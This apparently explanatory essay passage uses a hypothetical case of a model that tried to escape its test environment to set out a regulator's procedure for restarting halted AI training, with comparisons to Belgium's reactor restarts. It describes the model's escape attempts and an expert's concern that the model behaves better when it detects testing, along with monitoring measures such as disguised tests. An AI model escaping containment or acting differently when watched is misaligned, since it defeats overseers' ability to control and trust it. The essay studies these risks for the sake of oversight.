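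On day 0 they count 30, and training stops. Northland reports the incident to a country called Southland, which fears that an escaped model could attack its computer networks and asks Northland not to resume.

### Write the standard before anyone needs it

A regulator that writes its standard during a halt already knows roughly what the model can achieve and is under pressure from the developer to decide. It may also approve a method whose results the developer has already seen, as FANC probably did in 2015.

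Northland allows a restart only if the model escapes in 12 or fewer of 1,000 test runs, a lower limit than the one that triggered the halt. Test results vary by chance, so a model that escapes in exactly 2% of runs will score 20 or fewer more than half the time. If Northland reused the original limit, the developer could repeat the test until the model passed. The same model has only about a 4% chance of scoring 12 or fewer. The rules also limit how often the developer may take the test, since even a 4% chance adds up over many attempts.

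A regulator could also demand an explanation of why the model tried to escape. This is safer in principle, but an explanation may never be found. Electrabel never found out why the VB395 forging had become so brittle. Northland does not require an explanation, but it specifies that the limit applies to the best test available at the time of the decision.

### Compare results from the same test at the same settings

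During the halt, the developer retrains the model and improves the test, which had stopped each run after one hour and missed one of the ways out. Each run now lasts eight hours, and the test covers every known way out.

| Escapes in 1,000 runs | Old test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the time of the halt | 30 | 70 |
| After the first retraining (day 45) | 8 | 24 |
| After the second retraining (day 70) | Not run | 9 |

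Escapes fell by 73% on one test (from 30 to 8) and by 66% on the other (from 70 to 24). A newspaper that compares the first result with the latest one on day 45 will mix the two tests and report a fall of only one fifth, from 30 to 24. An opponent could wrongly compare 8 with 24 and claim that the model had become three times as dangerous. The recount of flaws in Doel 3 and Tihange 2 caused the same confusion.

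The regulator has to compare results from the same test to measure improvement, but it also has to choose which test the limit applies to when deciding on the restart. On day 45 the model passes the old test and fails the improved one. The developer objects that Northland chose the limit of 12 with the old test in mind, and that any model will look worse on a better test. The objection fails because Northland chose 12 to keep the real escape rate below 2%, and the improved test measures that rate better. It would be fair if the limit were only a convention. The halt continues until the second retraining brings the count down to 9.

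If the developer keeps a copy of the original AI model, anyone with access can run a new test on it. This is an advantage over reactors, since Electrabel could only reanalyse its old inspection data.

Two countries can compare results only if their developers measure the same thing. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The score depends on the text, so every developer would need to test on the same text.

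Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity also measures ability rather than behaviour. It could help show when a model has reached a threshold, but a regulator would still need something like the escape test to judge the safeguards.

### Decide which tests must come before the restart

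FANC left the irradiation of flaked steel until after the first restart, and the result then undermined the safety case. Since some research takes years, a better rule than requiring every test before a restart is to require those where a bad result would reverse the decision and the harm could happen before the result arrives. If such a test can't be done first, the regulator can use a cautious assumption instead, provided it checks that the safety case still holds under that assumption.

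Two pieces of work are missing in Northland. The first is a test of whether several copies of the model working together escape more often than one. The regulator requires this test before the restart because it takes 15 days and training will involve many copies at once. The testers count 7 escapes in 1,000 group runs. The second is a study of why the original model tried to get out, which would take six months. The regulator lets this study continue after the restart because the standard does not depend on the cause.

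### Have outsiders recompute the result

An outside laboratory can check how the developer scored a test, repeat the test with its own software, or design a new one. Repeating the test can reveal mistakes, but it does not show whether the test was suitable. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory recalculated the load on the flaws in the Belgian reactors but used Electrabel's method of grouping them.

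A new test matters more for AI than for reactor steel, because a developer that retrains a model until it passes may have taught it to pass that specific test. The outsiders should therefore keep at least one test that the developer has never seen.

Northland hires an institute that has never worked for the developer. It repeats the improved test with its own software and counts 11 escapes instead of 9. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the model still passes, but with only one escape to spare.

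Starting such a review takes time if the outside reviewers must first learn how the developer's systems work. Evaluators who already work inside the company could begin at once. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, after proposing that they get access similar to employees'. The objecting government may trust these evaluators less than a laboratory it has chosen, so the host country could let it choose a second reviewer.

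### Publish the dissent

Northland's regulator also has a panel of five experts, four of whom support the restart. The fifth thinks the model may detect when it is being tested and behave better then, in which case all the counts are too low.

The regulator could mention an expert's dissent in a summary, publish it in full after the decision, or publish it before the decision with a reply. The last option is best because it gives the objecting country a specific argument to examine and makes it harder for the regulator to ignore an argument it cannot refute. In 2015 FANC partly shared the concern of a single dissenting expert and sent Electrabel's formula back.

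Northland's regulator admits that it cannot rule out the dissenter's explanation. It adds a post-restart check in which testers disguise the escape test as routine work. The regulator may have to withhold details of an escape route because they could help someone copy it, but it can still publish the reasoning and the numbers.

### Give the objectors' experts access

German experts could question FANC, Belgium's nuclear regulator, but could not see some of the studies behind its answers. In a dispute over AI work, an objecting country can get summaries, full documents, supervised testing or a copy of the model. Northland offers supervised testing because it will not give a rival a copy, and summaries would not allow any real checking.

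Four experts from Southland spend ten days in a secure room at the developer's offices. They may run 200 tests of their own design and take home only the results. They run each test for 24 hours instead of eight and count five escapes.

Five escapes in 200 runs is a rate of 2.5%, but the sample is small. A model with a true rate of 1% would produce five or more escapes in 200 runs about one time in 20. The result is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the model is unsafe. The regulator repeats the 24-hour test 1,000 times and counts 17 escapes, which is above the limit of 12, so Southland's experts have found a weakness that everyone else had missed.

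### Set a deadline and decide whether work waits

Northland's rules allow 30 days for the review, starting on day 70, when the developer submits its case. Training stays halted during the review. The regulator can extend the halt only if someone names a test that could change the decision and can be finished soon. Germany's request to Belgium, by contrast, was open-ended.

An AI developer loses less by waiting than a reactor operator does in one respect, because it can use the idle chips for other work. But its competitors keep working during the halt, and Constantin quotes OpenAI as writing that its September halt came "at a real competitive cost". A developer in that position will accept a fixed delay more readily than an open-ended one.

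On day 100 the regulator approves the restart on the condition that the model works for no more than eight hours at a time during training, because it passed the eight-hour test and failed the 24-hour one.

### Define what stops the work again

FANC approved the restarts without setting a numerical threshold for shutting the reactors down again. Without such a threshold, people have to argue over each bad result while the work continues. A threshold matters more in AI because halts are likely to recur. According to Condon, OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

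The regulator can make the stop automatic or require a fresh decision each time. An automatic stop is faster and harder to talk down, but it will sometimes halt safe work because of a chance result. Northland chooses an automatic stop and sets the number high enough to make false alarms rare:

- Every ten days the testers run the eight-hour test and the disguised test, 1,000 times each.
- More than 20 escapes in either test stops training within a day.
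- A result between 13 and 20 doubles the frequency of testing.
- Any session longer than eight hours also stops training.
- Southland receives the results at the same time as the regulator.

### Name a forum that can rule in time

By the time the civil case against Tihange 2 ended, two thirds of the reactor's remaining life had passed. Northland's training run has 60 days left, so an ordinary court would almost certainly rule after the run had finished. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and its full proceedings usually take years.

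Two countries could instead name a small panel in advance, perhaps of three people, and give it a short deadline, such as two weeks. They would have to decide whether the panel may judge the model's safety afresh or only check whether the regulator followed its own published standard. The narrower task is more realistic because three people cannot redo a technical review in two weeks, but it depends on the regulator having already published a standard.

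Northland and Southland have each chosen one panel member and agreed on a third. Southland files its objection on day 103, arguing that the developer could quietly exceed the eight-hour limit, and training waits for the panel's decision. On day 117 the panel accepts the condition, because the standard requires tests under the conditions planned for training, but it orders Northland to give Southland the records of how long each session lasts.

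Training resumes on day 118. The third check falls on day 148, halfway through the remaining 60 days. The ordinary test records 10 escapes and the disguised one records 22. The developer stops training the same day, without anyone having to decide whether 22 is too many.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Northland and Southland had a test that both accepted, but real AI work has no counterpart to the American engineering code, which let reviewers calculate how far each flaw in the Belgian vessels was from its limit. AI developers use their own thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold describes what a model can do, and two laboratories could test the same model and disagree on whether it meets that threshold. An escape test covers only the situations its designers thought of. No one can yet convert "12 escapes in 1,000 runs" into a probability of serious harm outside the laboratory.

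A reactor also stays in one place, and its neighbours can tell from the electricity grid whether it is running. A model consists of numbers called weights, which anyone with access can copy. Halting a training run leaves existing versions intact, and the developer could continue from a copy in another data centre. Southland would need a way to verify the halt, such as the chip tracking in Scher and colleagues' draft. The weights could also be stolen. Landymore reported that Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a main reason for postponing its next training run.

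Secrecy would also be harder to overcome in an AI dispute. FANC published most of its expert reports, and a metallurgist gains no dangerous ability from reading them. But a detailed report on how a model broke out of a sandbox or attacked a network might help others do the same. Published test questions can also end up in later models' training data, which makes the test less useful. Governments may classify results that bear on their own cyber weapons or defences. Access for foreign experts is therefore more necessary but harder to arrange.

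Distance helped to define who could object to the Belgian restarts, because a radioactive cloud thins out as it travels. The authorities in Aachen could plan for that. An AI agent, however, can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door, so any country could have grounds to object when halted AI work resumes. But 190 governments cannot each have ten days in the developer's offices. One solution is to hear objections only from states that accept the same procedure when they halt AI work themselves, and to let those states appoint a joint team of experts.

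The most serious difference is rivalry. Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg gained no strategic advantage when a Belgian reactor was shut down, but the United States and China are competing to build the strongest AI, so each has a reason to prolong the other's halt and to distrust the other's objections. Condon quoted Trump rejecting calls for brakes with the words "we're leading China by a lot". Amodei, who wants to slow down, also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman describe a growing national stake in having the most capable systems.

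Rivalry also affects the country that halted, because a regulator that fears falling behind may accept thin evidence for resuming work, especially if a rival has not stopped. The procedure is therefore most likely to work between allies, or between rivals that have both agreed to halt at the same measured threshold.

### For and against a foreign veto

Southland could delay the restart but could not prevent it. Some would say it should have a veto, because its people share the risk of an escaped model but have no vote in Northland and may get few of the benefits. Northland's regulator answers to a government that wants the training to continue. If the harm could be worldwide and permanent, compensation is worthless, so consent has to come first. A veto would also make Northland take Southland's questions seriously, whereas Germany had no veto and Belgium could refuse its request within a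 day.

But the holder of a veto does not have to give a good reason. A rival could block every restart without losing anything, and a state that expected this would not sign the agreement. The veto may do more harm by discouraging the voluntary halts it was meant to support. Electrabel and OpenAI both stopped their own work when results went wrong. If stopping gave foreign governments control over when to resume, a developer with a worrying result would have a strong reason not to stop, or to keep the halt secret.

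Some objectors oppose the activity itself, as Germany's environment minister did with nuclear power. An AI objector might believe that nobody should build superintelligence, however well a model does in escape tests. That position may be right, but no test result could satisfy someone who holds it. Giving such an objector a veto would in effect permanently ban whichever developer stopped first, while developers that had never halted could continue.

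States should settle that question separately, by agreeing on whether anyone may train such models and up to what limit. The argument for consent is strongest there, because an agreed limit would bind every party before training begins. In a dispute over one halted run, opponents of the activity should still be heard on the evidence, because they have a strong motive to look for mistakes and a valid test result counts whatever the tester's motive.

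For a single restart, a limited power to delay seems better than a veto. An objector could delay the work for a fixed period by naming a test that might change the decision, and a panel could extend the delay if the regulator had ignored its own standard. This would not protect Southland from a regulator that carefully followed a weak standard. Southland's best chance to prevent a weak standard is before any halt, when Northland is writing the standard and neither country knows whose training run will be the first to stop.
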